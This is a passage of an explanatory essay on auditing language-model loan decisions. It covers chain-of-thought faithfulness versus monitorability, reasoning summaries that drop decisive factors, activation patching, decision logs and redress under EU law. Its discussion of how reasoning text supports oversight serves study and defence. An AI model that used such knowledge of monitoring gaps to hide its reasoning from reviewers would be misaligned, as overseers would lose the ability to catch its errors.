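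The reasoning can still help a reviewer find mistakes. If it contains "income of €200 a month" and the application lists €2,000, the reviewer has found a probable error, whether or not the rest of the text is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what the model computed, from monitorability, which is whether an outside reader can use the text to catch errors and other bad behaviour. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other. The paper recommends that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning state which property they mean, which text they examined and what access they had to it.

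Hosted models often return a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, that Google's Vertex service reserves the raw text for its own console, and that Anthropic's interface has settings for raw reasoning, a summary, or a signature with no text. Because this varies between models, a customer should check whether the text it receives from a particular model is complete. A summary can omit the decisive factor even when the full reasoning mentions it. If the full reasoning mentions that factor in 60 cases out of 100, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, the log will contain it in only 42 cases, and nothing will mark the other 58 as incomplete.

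### What internal analysis adds

Looking inside the model is more direct. In activation patching, a common technique, a researcher runs the model on two applications that differ only in the area. She then copies some internal values from the second run into the first and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, those values carry information about the area that affects the decision. A log can't show this. The test works even when the area never appears in the model's written reasoning.

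Researchers are applying such methods to written reasoning and to business problems. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the model's computation to detect unfaithful reasoning. In finance, Tatsat and Shater present internal analysis in *Beyond the black box* (2026) as a way to identify and locate changes in a language model's mechanisms. Debes says internal analysis can now show which parts of a text led to a decision, which people used SHAP and LIME to find out in the past.

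The lender can't do any of this with a hosted model, but the provider can, and so can any auditor it gives access to. If the lender analyses a model with public weights instead, the analysis has the same weakness as explaining a cheaper proxy.

Access to a model's internals doesn't fully explain its outputs. Debes also says that even the people who build these systems can give only approximate reasons for a particular output. Patching shows that certain internal values made a difference on the inputs the researcher tried, but she still has to work out what the values represent, and other parts of the model may do the same job on other inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* similarly does not treat findings about what a model represents and what influences its output as proof that its written reasoning is faithful. Internal analysis, like attribution, can't show whether an influence was justified.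 It also requires the exact input, which is another reason to keep the log.

### Whether logs, tests and redress are enough

Given these limits, a lender might reasonably stop producing attributions and spend the money on logs, tests and correcting mistakes. The $14,000 that a thousand attributions cost would buy a million test queries. Suppose the model reads "€2.000", which means two thousand euros in much of Europe, as two euros. A SHAP chart for one refused applicant would correctly show that income counted heavily against her, but not that the model had misread it. With a log, the lender can find all the applications that used this format, rerun them with the number written differently, and reopen the refusals that change, including those of people who never complained.

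People can also hold companies responsible without knowing how their software works. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer, and nobody needed to explain why the chatbot had written it, because the airline was responsible for what its website told customers. Sarkar makes the related point that users usually want to know whether an output is correct and what to do if it isn't. People can often check that without relying on the model.

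The argument is weaker for a refused loan. The passenger could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's real policy, but an applicant who receives only the word "refused" has nothing to compare it with. She may not realise she has grounds to complain, so a complaints procedure is of little use to her. The AI Act's logging rules give authorities, but not applicants, access to the logs. Debes warns that people can't challenge credit decisions whose reasons nobody understands, and he expects many companies to answer the Act with documents that look thorough but don't help anyone audit the system. A large log archive that nobody tests would be an example. Tests can also miss any influence that nobody thought to check, such as the name of the applicant's employer.

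In the EU, the lender also can't offer redress instead of reasons when a fully automated refusal has serious effects, because the GDPR entitles the applicant to know the procedure and principles the lender actually applied. A log doesn't contain those principles unless the lender wrote them into the model's instructions and the model followed them. But the log makes it easier to give her reasons she can check. The lender can send her the facts it gave the model, let her correct a wrong income or an old debt, rerun her application, and tell her whether the answer changed.
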